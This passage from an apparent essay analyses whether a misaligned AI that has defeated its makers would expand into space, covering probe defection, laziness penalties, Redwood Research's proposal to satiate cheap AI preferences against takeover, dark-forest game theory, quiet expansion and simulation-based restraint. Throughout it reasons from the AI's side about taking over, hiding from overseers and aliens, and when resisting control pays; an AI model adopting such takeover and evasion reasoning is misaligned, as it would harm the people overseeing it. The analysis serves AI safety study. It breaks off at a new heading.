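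Suppose launching probes adds a 10⁻⁹ chance that one becomes a rival and destroys the sandwich. The table shows how the result depends on the numbers, which are all illustrative.

| Situation | Most that expansion can add | Danger from the probes | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten checks done at home, shared doubt of 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | Stays at home |
| The same, but probes carry no danger and no other cost | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | Expands |
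| Four checks done, no more possible at home | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Expands |
| Distant matter could settle a tenth of the shared doubt | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | Expands |

The outcome depends on terms that most people would round to zero. In the first row, the danger is 100 billion times larger than the gain, so the AI should stay at home. But if the danger and every other downside are exactly zero, the same gain is enough reason for it to expand across the universe.

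The cases in the last two rows are less likely than they look. Mercury alone has enough mass for about 3 × 10²⁶ one-gram devices for checking sandwiches, so an AI would hardly run out of checks at home. Distant stars would help reduce its doubt only if matter at home could not, for example if it needed an experiment that used more than a star's worth of energy. They could also help defend the sandwich against aliens, which is the same reason for expansion that applied to an AI guarding its home planet.

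The calculation changes if the AI only had to deliver a sandwich once. Nobody can undo a delivery, so a rival can do harm only if the delivery failed and the AI would otherwise have noticed and fixed it. If the chance of that is 10⁻²⁰, the danger from the probes shrinks to about 10⁻²⁹. Expansion is then worthwhile if it would uncover more than a billionth of the remaining errors. An AI that has finished its task has almost nothing left to lose, so it is more willing to take risks for tiny gains than an AI with something to protect.

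The same reasoning explains a surprising claim in *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, that an AI told to make ten million paperclips every year might be fairly safe. Each year, tearing up the Earth to recount that year's paperclips would put the next year's at risk, because it might set off a geological disaster, anger a creator who might exist, or provoke people into resisting. Each of these is unlikely, but more likely than a counting mistake remaining after thousands of recounts.

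A real AI also might not detect such small gains. Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits, so an AI that stored the probability that its goal had been met would round 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to exactly 1 and find nothing left to gain. If it instead stored the probability that its goal had not been met, it could record 10⁻²⁰. Two AIs with the same goal could therefore behave in opposite ways depending on which probability their designers had them store.

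### Probes that change their goals

For an AI with a small goal, the chance that a probe turns against it is often the only downside that matters. A paperclip maximiser can accept some disloyal copies in exchange for a universe of paperclips, but an AI that wants one sandwich gains so little from expanding that even very reliable copies may not be reliable enough. If it sent a copy to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars and wanted the chance that any of them was disloyal to stay below 10⁻²⁰, each copy could have at most a 4 × 10⁻³² chance of turning against it.

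The AI might be able to keep accidental copying errors rare enough. A 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the whole program, would miss only about one random change in 10⁷⁷. But a copy's goals could also change in other ways. It might revise them after long reflection, or someone might tamper with it. Like Armstrong's satisficers, it might find that the easiest way to do its job is to build something less restrained. Comparing copies would not reveal a flaw in the original design, because every copy would have it. Before launching, the AI would have to be more certain of its engineering than of almost anything else.

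An AI whose goal can be fully met could, like an AI guarding its home planet, send out only simple machines that can't copy themselves. These would increase its certainty that the goal is met by less than self-copying machines would, but even that larger increase would be minute. The AI might also not expand at all, and a designer could try to ensure this by making it dislike effort.

### Whether laziness would keep it at home

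A very slight dislike of effort would be enough to stop the AI from expanding for the sake of certainty. The 1,000-tonne probe takes about 1.4 × 10²² joules, and the extra certainty in the example is worth 10⁻²⁰, so the AI should decline to launch if each joule it uses lowers its value by more than about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. At that rate it could use the Sun's entire output for a year and lose less than a hundred-millionth of its total value, so the penalty would make no difference to anything it did at home.

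Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that laziness would fail for another reason. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, they describe someone who hates work and sees a good chance to create a servant who will do all of it forever. Even a person who merely wanted the job done might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the same website, says that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium" and adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind removing its own laziness if doing so took little effort.

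If a lazy AI builds a servant AI to do its work, whether the servant expands into space depends on what the effort penalty covers and what goal the servant has. If the penalty covers only the lazy AI's own effort, the servant's work doesn't count against it. If the penalty covers all the energy used as a result of the lazy AI's choices, a hard-working servant is as bad as working hard itself. A servant that wants exactly one sandwich has no more use for a galaxy than the AI that built it, except to become more certain that it has met its goal. The danger is that a lazy AI would also put little effort into specifying the servant's goal, and might build one that wants as many sandwiches as possible.

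Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that trained laziness would survive as an AI became more capable. They expect developers to get a "surface patch", because they think it is simpler for a mind to plan by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They also expect AI companies to avoid laziness because it is less profitable. These are predictions rather than results. Their argument about simplicity would apply equally to a design with a ceiling on value, but a ceiling can be a very simple rule, such as min(*N*, 9). A limit on effort is harder to write down, because it has to define what counts as effort and whose effort counts.

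### One preference that is never satisfied

The AIs discussed so far each have one goal, but most minds want many things. On the If Anyone Builds It page about whether an AI could be satisfied, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people stop worrying about oxygen once they have enough, but few would refuse an easy chance to get much richer or improve the world. Someone with both kinds of preference can't be fully satisfied, because the second kind remains unmet. An AI might meet nearly all of its goals with a single nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the remaining one. They argue that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit.

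The arithmetic supports them for any preference that grows in proportion to resources. Suppose an AI values meeting all of its limited goals at 1, and also values each star it holds at 10⁻²⁰. The stars of the Milky Way are then worth 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, enough to outweigh the 10⁻⁹ danger from probes. All the stars within reach are worth about 4, four times as much as all its limited goals. The danger would keep the AI from filling the galaxy only if it valued each star at less than about 4 × 10⁻²¹, and from expanding into the whole reachable universe only if it valued each star at less than about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁰.

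Their argument can also count against expansion, because an AI with many preferences may have one that expansion would violate. A preference for leaving stars as they are, with the same tiny weight per star, would exactly cancel the gain. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* makes this point about the Earth, where a preference for preserving biodiversity would conflict with using up every resource.

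*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes the same effect in human politics. After a huge economic expansion, a small share of output could nearly satisfy every value with diminishing returns. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, for example, 5 per cent of it would give everyone a yearly income of $40,000. Even weak concerns would then start to matter. A government that cared mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while its country was poor and restrict it once the country was rich enough.

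An AI that controls a star system needs almost none of its resources to meet its limited goals. Nearly all the rest therefore goes to whatever it cares about without limit, even if it cares only slightly. A slight concern for its makers might also be enough for it to leave them a planet, but it would still send out its probes.

### Satisfying an AI before it takes over

Humans could also try to meet a misaligned AI's limited goals themselves. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as nobody catches it undermining their control. The most likely such preference is for high scores in training, which developers can satisfy by recording a perfect score without changing the deployed AI. The post compares this preference to hunger, which isn't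 a moral motive but rarely makes people dangerous unless they have to lie or steal to eat.

Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI likes about as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best cheap outcome it could have. In theory, an AI whose preferences were all cheap to satisfy would then try to take over only if its chance of success was greater than 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it was 90 per cent confident that they would, it would need a better than 89 per cent chance of success. When a version of this was tried on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing its task well, and in the other it declined to choose.

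Redwood Research itself describes several limits to the proposal. An AI may be too confident of winning or may not believe the promises, and it may work less hard once it has what it wants. It may also have ambitions that cannot be satisfied cheaply. For example, an AI that is 90 per cent cheaply satisfied and 10 per cent ambitious becomes, in effect, entirely ambitious once the cheap part has been met, except that it is more afraid of being caught. Redwood Research also says that the approach will not work indefinitely, because there would still be a high risk of an AI vastly more powerful than humanity taking control.

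Giving an AI perfect scores could prevent a takeover only while the AI was too weak to destroy its makers and escape the consequences. If it took over anyway, it could give itself perfect scores. An AI that wanted nothing else would have little reason to expand into space except to protect its supply of them, but one with a tenth of its motivation left over for other goals would use almost everything it controlled to pursue those goals.

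## An AI that fears other civilizations

For the AIs discussed so far, the main danger in sending out probes has been that a copy might turn against them. Probes might also reveal the AI to other civilizations. If older civilizations destroy whatever they find, even an AI that wants every star in reach might do best to stay home and avoid detection.

### The dark forest argument

This idea takes its name from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. Liu compares the universe to a forest where every civilization is "an armed hunter stalking through the trees". A hunter who finds another living thing shoots it, however harmless it looks. The argument behind the image has four steps:

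1. Every civilization puts its own survival first, and because the universe's resources are limited, others may one day compete for them.
2. No civilization can be sure what another intends. Messages take years to arrive and may be lies, and even two peaceful civilizations can't rule out that the other is frightened enough to attack. This is the "suspicion chain".
3. Technology can leap ahead, so a weak civilization may soon be a strong one. At a distance of 1,000 light-years, a hunter sees its target as it was 1,000 years ago, and a missile needs at least another 1,000 years to get there. Two thousand years took humanity from the Roman Empire to spacecraft that have left the solar system.
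4. The safest policy is therefore to destroy others on sight and, because they will reason the same way, to stay hidden.

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2023), an economics discussion paper from the research institute IZA, presents the argument as two small games. In the first, Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and a civilization at the nearby star Proxima Centauri that hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. In the second, that civilization has already heard from Earth and can either strike or do nothing and risk a later strike from Earth. Destroying the other side has a positive payoff, being destroyed has a negative one, and every other outcome counts as zero. Earth then does best to stay silent, and the other civilization does best to strike. But the payoffs guarantee this result, because a strike in these games uses no resources, never misses and has no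 witnesses. Naudé mentions that an attacker might reveal its own position, but the games leave this out.

Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analysed several more games based on Liu's novels. In one, hiding is always best, because a civilization that reveals its position invites destruction by its known rival or by an unknown one. In another, many civilizations have found the same planet, and each wants it destroyed but would prefer that another civilization do it. If *v* is the benefit of destroying the planet and *c* is the cost of launching, a civilization gains *v* − *c* by launching. By waiting, it gains *v* multiplied by the chance that another civilization launches. These gains are equal when that chance is 1 − *c*/*v*. With many civilizations, the chance that at least one launches approaches the same value, so if *c* is a tenth of *v*,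 the planet has about a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed.

### Why hunters might hold their fire

The possible presence of unseen observers weakens the case for striking first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike first, nine about civilizations and seven about human conflict, and found that ten of them assume all the parties involved are known. In space, nobody knows all the parties. An unseen one might punish a strike, or help a civilization that refrains from one.

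Dam calculated how likely this must be before the simple answer can fail. In one example, an agent that wants only to survive as long as possible faces a known enemy that will keep attacking. Each attack succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the agent's own strike succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks. If no unseen party acts, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of three steps if it strikes, and of 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, as long as it puts the chance of an unseen party acting at no more than

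*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the advantage of striking when no unseen party acts (0.722 steps in the example), *a* is the chance of getting through a quiet step, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. With *a* = 0.9 and *n* = 2, the limit is 44.5 per cent. If the agent thinks an unseen party is more likely than that to act, another choice is better under some beliefs about what that party would do.

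The limit is below one half however much the agent knows about its enemy. Over 200 later steps it falls to 3.9 per cent, but only because Dam allows for unseen helpers that can make survival almost certain. Without helpers it stays at about 47 per cent. The fourth step of the dark forest argument therefore needs an assumption about unseen parties. Striking could still be right, since a belief that favours restraint may be strange.

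Others have argued without mathematics that civilizations have reasons not to attack one another. Dam reports that Yu (2015) thought a discoverer should limit contact rather than attack, because a more advanced civilization might see the attack. Jebari and Asker (2024) argued that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many, and that something keeps them from attacking one another. The more reason civilizations have not to attack, the less an AI has to fear from being noticed.

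### How much danger keeps an AI at home

An AI that wants survival only as a means will accept some danger if the gain is large enough. Suppose that it has one star and could expand to *N* stars, but expansion would reveal it to others, who would destroy it and everything it has with probability *h*. Suppose also that staying at home is perfectly safe. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it compares 1 at home with an expected (1 − *h*) × *N* abroad, so it should expand if

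*h* < 1 − 1/*N*

If expanding could gain the AI a billion stars, less than half a per cent of the Milky Way, it would stay at home only if it thought expansion was more than 99.9999999 per cent likely to get it destroyed. It is hard to see how it could be so sure, because a galaxy with no other civilizations would look the same as one full of hostile civilizations that stay silent. If it thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that the galaxy was empty, expansion would be worth a thousand times as much as staying at home.

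AIs that value resources differently have much lower thresholds. The table gives them for the same billion stars.

| How the AI values resources | Stays at home if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their amount | 0.999999999 |
| Each doubling equally, starting from one kilogram | 0.23 |
| With a ceiling, 99.9 per cent of which it can reach at home | 0.001 |
| With a ceiling that home resources miss by 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

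The second row uses the earlier figure of 101 doublings for the Sun's mass. A billion stars add 30 more, which is 0.23 of the total of 131. In the last two rows, expansion can add no more than the small shortfall, so an equally small danger outweighs it. An AI whose goal can be fully met is therefore easy to deter from leaving, though it also has little reason to leave.

### Why staying at home may not be safe

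The calculation assumes that an AI is safe if it stays at home. One reason to doubt this is that its home may already be visible to other civilizations. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, notes that NASA is planning a telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, to search the atmospheres of distant planets for signs of life such as oxygen and methane. The Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, so any hunter within two billion light-years could in principle have learned that something lives here. An AI could remove the oxygen, but the light that has already left Earth would still reveal it.

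A hunter who took the third step of the argument seriously would not wait for radio signals before shooting. The Earth's survival suggests that no such hunters are in range, though this is weak evidence for the same reason as the absence of earlier arrivals. For an AI on a living planet, what matters is how much danger expansion adds. If staying at home already carries a risk *h*₀, the AI should expand when

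(1 − *h*) × *N* > 1 − *h*₀

Expansion might make the AI safer, because a civilization spread over many stars is harder to destroy. If hunters had a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying any one settlement, independently of the others, an AI with one settlement would survive 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 settlements, at least one would survive more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The independence is doubtful, since hunters who captured one settlement might learn where the rest were. But if it holds even roughly, fear gives an AI with a bounded goal a reason to spread that it would otherwise lack. This applies only if the AI can meet its goal anywhere, so an AI that cares about one forest on one planet gains nothing from a surviving copy elsewhere.

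Fear of rivals is also a reason to expand early. Naudé discusses this argument alongside the dark forest, as part of what he calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. The other reasons he gives are that a planet's resources eventually limit growth and that natural selection may favour civilizations that expand. He quotes Miller and Felton (2017), who thought that even a peaceful species with no wish to expand should worry about aggressive ones, so colonizing its neighbourhood might be "a prudent means of self-defense". In a footnote he cites a warning from Baum and colleagues (2011) that a civilization that appears to be expanding rapidly may provoke a pre-emptive strike. Naudé uses both arguments to show that alien AIs would be dangerous, but they have opposite implications for whether a frightened AI should expand.

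An AI that fears other civilizations has a reason to expand early. A rival travelling at half the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, so an AI that hid for that long might then face an opponent with hundreds of billions of stars. An AI that expanded first could occupy planets before rivals evolved on them, and so avoid having to fight them. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) proposes that the first civilization to travel between stars wipes out all competition in this way, mostly without noticing, as builders destroy an anthill.

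The same paper cites a reply by Carl Sagan and William Newman to an earlier version of the idea. They thought that intelligent species would foresee this outcome, refrain from uncontrolled growth and try to destroy any species that did not. Such hunters would threaten an expanding AI, but to catch every new expander early they would need weapons or watchers throughout the galaxy, so they would have expanded themselves. The same is true of the civilization in the "Berserker" hypothesis, which sends out probes to destroy possible rivals before they become dangerous. A hunter could instead fire missiles from home, but it would have to notice each new expander from a distance and hit it before it had spread too far.

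Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster because it may need AI to detect and resist alien AIs. This doesn't follow from the dangers he describes. He cites Hanson's estimate that humanity can expect to meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years, so taking an extra century to make AI safe would hardly affect the outcome. He is more cautious about the arguments for these dangers. He writes that human fears come from human evolution, and that AIs might prefer to cooperate with or avoid one another, or might make everything they want at home.

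### Expanding unseen

A frightened AI doesn't have to choose between staying at home and enclosing stars. Ivliev argues that expansion becomes too useful and too cheap for every civilization to refuse once it reaches a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, but that it would probably be quiet. The threshold consists of six capabilities:

- AI that can plan and manage long projects without constant supervision
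- robots that build and repair things in many environments
- the use of local materials
- the manufacture of at least some critical parts away from the home planet
- computers that run for centuries on local energy
- probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars

Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having all of them. An AI that had killed its makers would already need most of them, at least on its own planet, to keep its machines running.

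In his example, a 10-kilogram probe travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what a square kilometre near the Earth receives from the Sun in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, they would number between a million and a billion within a few million years, and could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

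Ivliev's test for whether this is worth doing is

*pV* > *c*

where *V* is the value that a civilization places on its long-term survival and on preserving its knowledge, *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilization confined to one place, and *c* is the share of its energy that the programme uses. One launch a year takes about one part in seven billion of a power supply of 10¹⁶ watts, which is his lower figure for a civilization that commands a planet's energy. Almost any worry about catastrophe is then enough. But unlike the gain-versus-cost test, this one has no term for the danger that expansion creates. Ivliev relies on limited copying, local inspections and the launching civilization's power to shut down any probe. An order to shut down a probe 30,000 light-years away would take 30,000 years to arrive, and a disloyal probe might ignore it.

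Some of his reasons for expecting quiet expansion depend on motives that a misaligned AI may not have. He expects probes to serve as backups, computers and sources of future options, which would be useful to almost any AI. He also expects them to preserve genomes and to observe living planets without disturbing them. An AI that had killed its makers would be unlikely to care about either, so it would need another reason to restrain itself, such as fear of hunters.

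Suppose that hiding limits an AI to a hundredth of the resources it could otherwise use. With a billion stars, it would still have ten million times as much as at home, so an AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would expand quietly rather than stay put, even if it was extremely frightened. It would choose quiet over open expansion only if expanding openly cut its chance of survival more than a hundredfold. If quiet expansion were perfectly safe, this would require *h* for open expansion to be above 99 per cent. Hiding for a while would be better than hiding permanently, because the AI could claim stars quietly and exploit them later, when it was strong enough not to worry. Its silence might therefore last only a few million years.

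Waste heat would not reveal a network like Ivliev's. All the energy that an AI uses eventually turns into heat, so a swarm of collectors that caught all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would radiate as much power as the Sun does now, but as infrared, at roughly 120 °C. Ivliev cites G-HAT, a survey of satellite data that looked for galaxies giving off much of their starlight as heat and found no obvious cases. But a billion small probes using a megawatt each would together need only one part in 400 billion of the Sun's output. The network would not noticeably dim any star either. Even an AI that took 1 per cent of a star's light, about 20 million times what the Earth receives, would be hard to detect, because astronomers can't predict a star's brightness that precisely and dust around stars also glows in the infrared.

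Ivliev doesn't think quiet expansion explains why nobody seems to be here. If an old civilization had passed the threshold close enough to reach us, he would expect some of its probes in or near the solar system. He concludes that probably none did. The evidence is thin, because people have hardly begun to search the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small probes.

### Waiting for a colder universe

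An AI might also expand and then do almost nothing for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that we see no signs of advanced civilizations because they are waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons. Waiting would suit an AI that wanted to compute as much as possible, such as one calculating decimals of pi, because computing takes less energy at lower temperatures.

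Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and *k* is a constant of physics. Some computations avoid erasure, but correcting errors requires it. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of empty space will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The same energy would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues note that the Earth's mass, turned into energy at that time, could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now. For a more realistic machine, they suggest starting at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, some 270 billion years from now. By the same formula, the gain would then be about 300 million, which is still plenty of reason to wait.

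Under the hypothesis, civilizations still need to expand. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization with a bounded goal could wait at home, but that this wouldn't explain the absence of impatient ones. They assume that early civilizations spread over large volumes, coordinate well, hold what they have taken and leave few visible traces, and that at least some of them then choose to wait.

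A sleeping AI also has a reason to fear newcomers. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a similar problem for civilizations that travel at nearly the speed of light. Time passes slowly for them, so dangerous rivals can appear with little warning, which gives them reason either to hide or to send out Berserkers. Humanity went from hunting and gathering to interstellar probes in about 10,000 years, a tiny fraction of 270 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect a waiting civilization to leave machines on guard, which might stop younger civilizations from launching self-copying probes. One old civilization could then keep a whole region quiet, even if others there wanted to expand.

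Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that an AI has no reason to wait for a colder universe while it still has other matter to use. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and the original argument assumes that this disorder must go into the radiation that fills space. But today's universe is full of matter that can absorb disorder, because its parts are at different temperatures. An AI can run an engine between something hot and something cold and erase bits until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky. Computing this way today doesn't reduce how much the AI can compute later.

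Waiting would help only once the AI controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. Even then, it could enclose some of the cold radiation in a large container and dump disorder there, as long as it had spare matter for the walls. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives an AI an additional reason to seize as much of the universe as it can, including matter that is otherwise useless. They say the same of any project that uses up order, such as art on the scale of a galaxy. They admit that their model is crude. It ignores the fact that the radiation thins out, which might undermine both sides of the argument.

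A waiting AI would give off almost no waste heat, so whether astronomers would notice it depends on what it does to the stars. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would put the stars out before it went dormant, even if it could convert matter entirely into energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, but that small share of the mass of the Milky Way's stars equals roughly 40 million Suns. Taking apart a star like the Sun would need less than 10⁴² joules and could save about 10⁴⁴. An AI that couldn't convert matter entirely into energy would have even more reason to put the stars out, because hydrogen would be its main fuel and the stars are burning it. In either case, the missing starlight would reveal the AI, unless it left the stars shining for fear of being noticed.

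## An AI that suspects it is simulated or bargains with distant agents

An AI has reason to fear other civilizations only if they might one day reach it, but two other arguments for restraint involve agents it will never meet. An AI may suspect that it lives in a computer simulation, and choose not to expand in order to please whoever runs it. Or it may use some of its resources to serve agents too far away to contact, because it expects them to do the same for it. Fear of simulators could influence any AI that cares about the effects of its actions, because simulators can react to what it does. Bargaining with distant agents makes sense only under a disputed theory of rational choice, since they can't react.

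### Why a newly powerful AI might doubt its world

Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) argues that at least one of three claims is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilization runs many simulations of its own history, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. If mature civilizations exist and run many simulations, simulated people greatly outnumber the rest, and nobody can easily tell which kind they are.

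An AI that has just defeated its makers has even more reason to suspect it is simulated. In *The Control Problem*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that an AI at this stage uses only a small fraction of one planet's resources, so simulating it takes far fewer resources than simulating an AI that spans galaxies. For example, suppose that a civilization with a billion stars spends the output of one Sun-like star on simulations, and that simulating an AI takes as much energy as the AI itself would use. That star could power 2.2 billion simulated AIs at once, each with as much energy as the Earth gets in sunlight. Even if only one real AI in a thousand grew into such a civilization, simulated AIs would outnumber real ones by about two million to one. By contrast, simulating a single AI that used the energy of a billion stars would take all the civilization's energy.

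An AI that stays home because it suspects it is simulated could still run simulations itself, if it had any reason to. One star is enough to run billions of them, so its restraint need not undermine the suspicion behind it, even though it never becomes a galactic civilization.

Newly powerful AIs might also be especially interesting to simulate. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, guessed from the stories and games people enjoy now that future simulators might prefer "pivotal" people and events. An AI's first decision about whether to leave its planet would surely count as pivotal.

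### What simulators might do

Hanson advises weighing an action's results in each world one might be in by the probability of being in that world. His example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation covers the building and perhaps a few people outside, and it may end when the guest gets bored. A simulated partygoer who knew this would try to keep the guest entertained and would have little reason to save for retirement.

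Most of Hanson's conclusions for people also apply to an AI. Its world may end soon, so it should care less about the distant future. Distant stars may be simulated only in outline, which would make them worthless to it. Its simulators may also reward conduct they approve of and punish the rest.

An AI that suspects it is simulated might stay at home to keep its simulation running, even if it believes that the simulators have no moral view about expansion. Bostrom (2001), in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, a message about a draft of Hanson's essay, thought that simulators would often end simulations that came to need a lot of computing power, which would happen when the inhabitants became posthuman. Spreading to other stars could greatly increase the computing power a simulation needs.

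Simulators could avoid some of this computation. Hanson notes that simulations usually compute some places in more detail than others, and a radio message from a probe would take little computation to fake. A colony is harder to fake because the probe carries a copy of the AI, which would have to think as well as the original. The simulators could avoid this problem by making every probe fail. An AI that had settled many stars should therefore become more confident that it was real, because few simulations would continue that far. Its fear of simulators would be strongest before the first launch.

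### How large a reward would have to be

Bostrom argued in *The Control Problem* that the effect on an AI depends on its goal. Suppose that an AI's credence that it is simulated is *q*, and that expansion would give it *N* more stars if it is real and nothing if it isn't. If simulators reward it with the equivalent of *S* stars for staying at home, restraint is better when

*q* × *S* > (1 − *q*) × *N*

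With a credence of 0.999 and a billion stars at stake, the right side is a million. To restrain an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, the simulators would therefore have to give it about a million stars. The table compares this AI with two others, using the same assumptions about their goals as the calculation for an AI that fears attack.

| How the AI values resources | Reward needed at a credence of 0.5 | Reward needed at a credence of 0.999 |
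|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their amount | A billion stars | A million stars |
| Each doubling equally | A billion stars | 2 per cent more than its home star provides |
| With a ceiling, 99.9 per cent of which it can reach at home | 0.1 per cent of its best possible result | 0.0001 per cent of its best possible result |

In the first row, threats cannot replace rewards, because an AI that stays home has only one star to lose. Even if simulators were certain to end any simulation in which it launched a probe, a one in a thousand chance of gaining a billion stars would outweigh the risk of losing that star, as it would for an AI that feared attack.

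The mere possibility that other stars aren't real matters even less. The 1,000-tonne probe takes so little energy that a patient AI expecting neither reward nor punishment should launch it unless it puts the chance that the stars are real below about one in 10¹². This holds even if the AI counts only one year of the new star's output. A credence of 0.999 that the stars aren't real divides the value of a distant star by a thousand however long the journey takes, whereas exponential discounting reduces that value more for longer journeys.

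Running more simulations doesn't make it easier for simulators to restrain a maximiser. If the AI's credence matches the actual numbers, a credence of 0.999 that it is simulated means 999 simulated AIs for every real one. Giving each of them a million stars takes about a billion stars, which is what the one real AI gives up. With more simulations, each AI would accept a smaller reward, but the simulators would have to reward more AIs, so the total would stay the same. They would gain only if they valued an untouched star more than one of their own, or if they could offer a reward that took fewer resources. Simulated paperclips might be such a reward, but an AI that wanted physical ones would not accept them. Bostrom expected a paperclip maximiser to behave much as if it were certain that its world was real, because its actions matter far more if that world is real.

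An AI that can be satisfied with resources at home is much easier to influence. Bostrom's examples are an AI that wants forty-five virtual paperclips and one that wants "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that its makers generate in advance and hand out for good behaviour. In his illustration, the first token provides 99 per cent of the AI's maximum value, and the second provides 99 per cent of what remains. Simulators could grant either wish using very few resources, so much of the AI's expected value might come from worlds in which it is simulated. Bostrom concluded that "a mere line in the sand, backed by the clout of a nonexistent simulator" could restrain an AI better than a steel door. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology.

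Bostrom argued that an AI's fear of being in a simulation might stop it from taking over the world at all. If simulators reward good conduct, the AI should neither kill its makers nor colonize space, and its makers could then expand into space themselves. This fear would explain an AI that killed everyone and then stayed on Earth only if the AI believed that simulators object to expansion but not to killing. The argument that simulators want to save computing does fit this case, because a planet without people takes less computing to simulate and a galaxy of colonies takes more.

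### Whether simulators' wishes cancel out

In the same exchange of messages, Hal Finney objected to Hanson that such speculations "hinge so much on the desires and motivations of those running the simulations". Hanson's reply quoted an example from Mark Walker. If the experimenters want to know what happens in worlds whose inhabitants don't suspect they are simulated, the inhabitants should act as if they were not. An AI that followed this advice would expand as a real one would.

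Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They see no particular reason why simulators would favour AIs that treat people well. An AI that worries about such simulators should also consider that some alien might be upset if it didn't kill the humans. It would then have to weigh these remote possibilities against the certain usefulness of the Earth's resources.

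For an AI with a low ceiling, the cancellation would have to be extremely precise. Suppose the AI in the last row of the table, with a credence of 0.999, would lose everything if punished. Restraint is better if the chance that simulators punish expansion exceeds the chance that they punish staying at home by more than about one in a million. An AI that thought carefully about simulators would probably find at least that much difference, in one direction or the other.

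Hanson's essay contains reasons for both expansion and restraint. If descendants prefer to simulate worlds that resemble their own past, their simulated ancestors should try to look as if they will become rich and powerful, which for an AI would mean preparing to expand. He also advises people to be entertaining, and an AI that stayed at home for a million years would be dull to watch. The argument that expansion takes more computing to simulate supports restraint, and it is probably the firmest of these reasons because computing uses resources whatever the simulators want. But if they run simulations to watch a pivotal event, they may end this one soon after the AI makes its decision, whichever way it decides. Restraint would then gain the AI little, or nothing if it had already finished its task and had nothing left to protect.

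An AI might also be able to tell that its world is real. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a proposal, which they attribute to AI researchers, to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it is never sure it has left them. They expect this to fail because reality would be the first place the AI found that has simple physical laws, far more computing power than the AI uses, and a plausible account of how the AI came to exist. They also imagine the AI making a brilliant stock trade and seeing a billion trades made with human intelligence in response over the next day, which its makers could hardly fake.

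These tests would expose a simulation run by humans, but one run by a civilization that could simulate billions of worlds might pass them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence may worry a little about such simulators, but they think the worry would be too small to make it spare anyone. They are right about an AI with an open-ended goal, but an AI satisfied with the resources at home could act on even a very small worry.

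### How agents could bargain without contact

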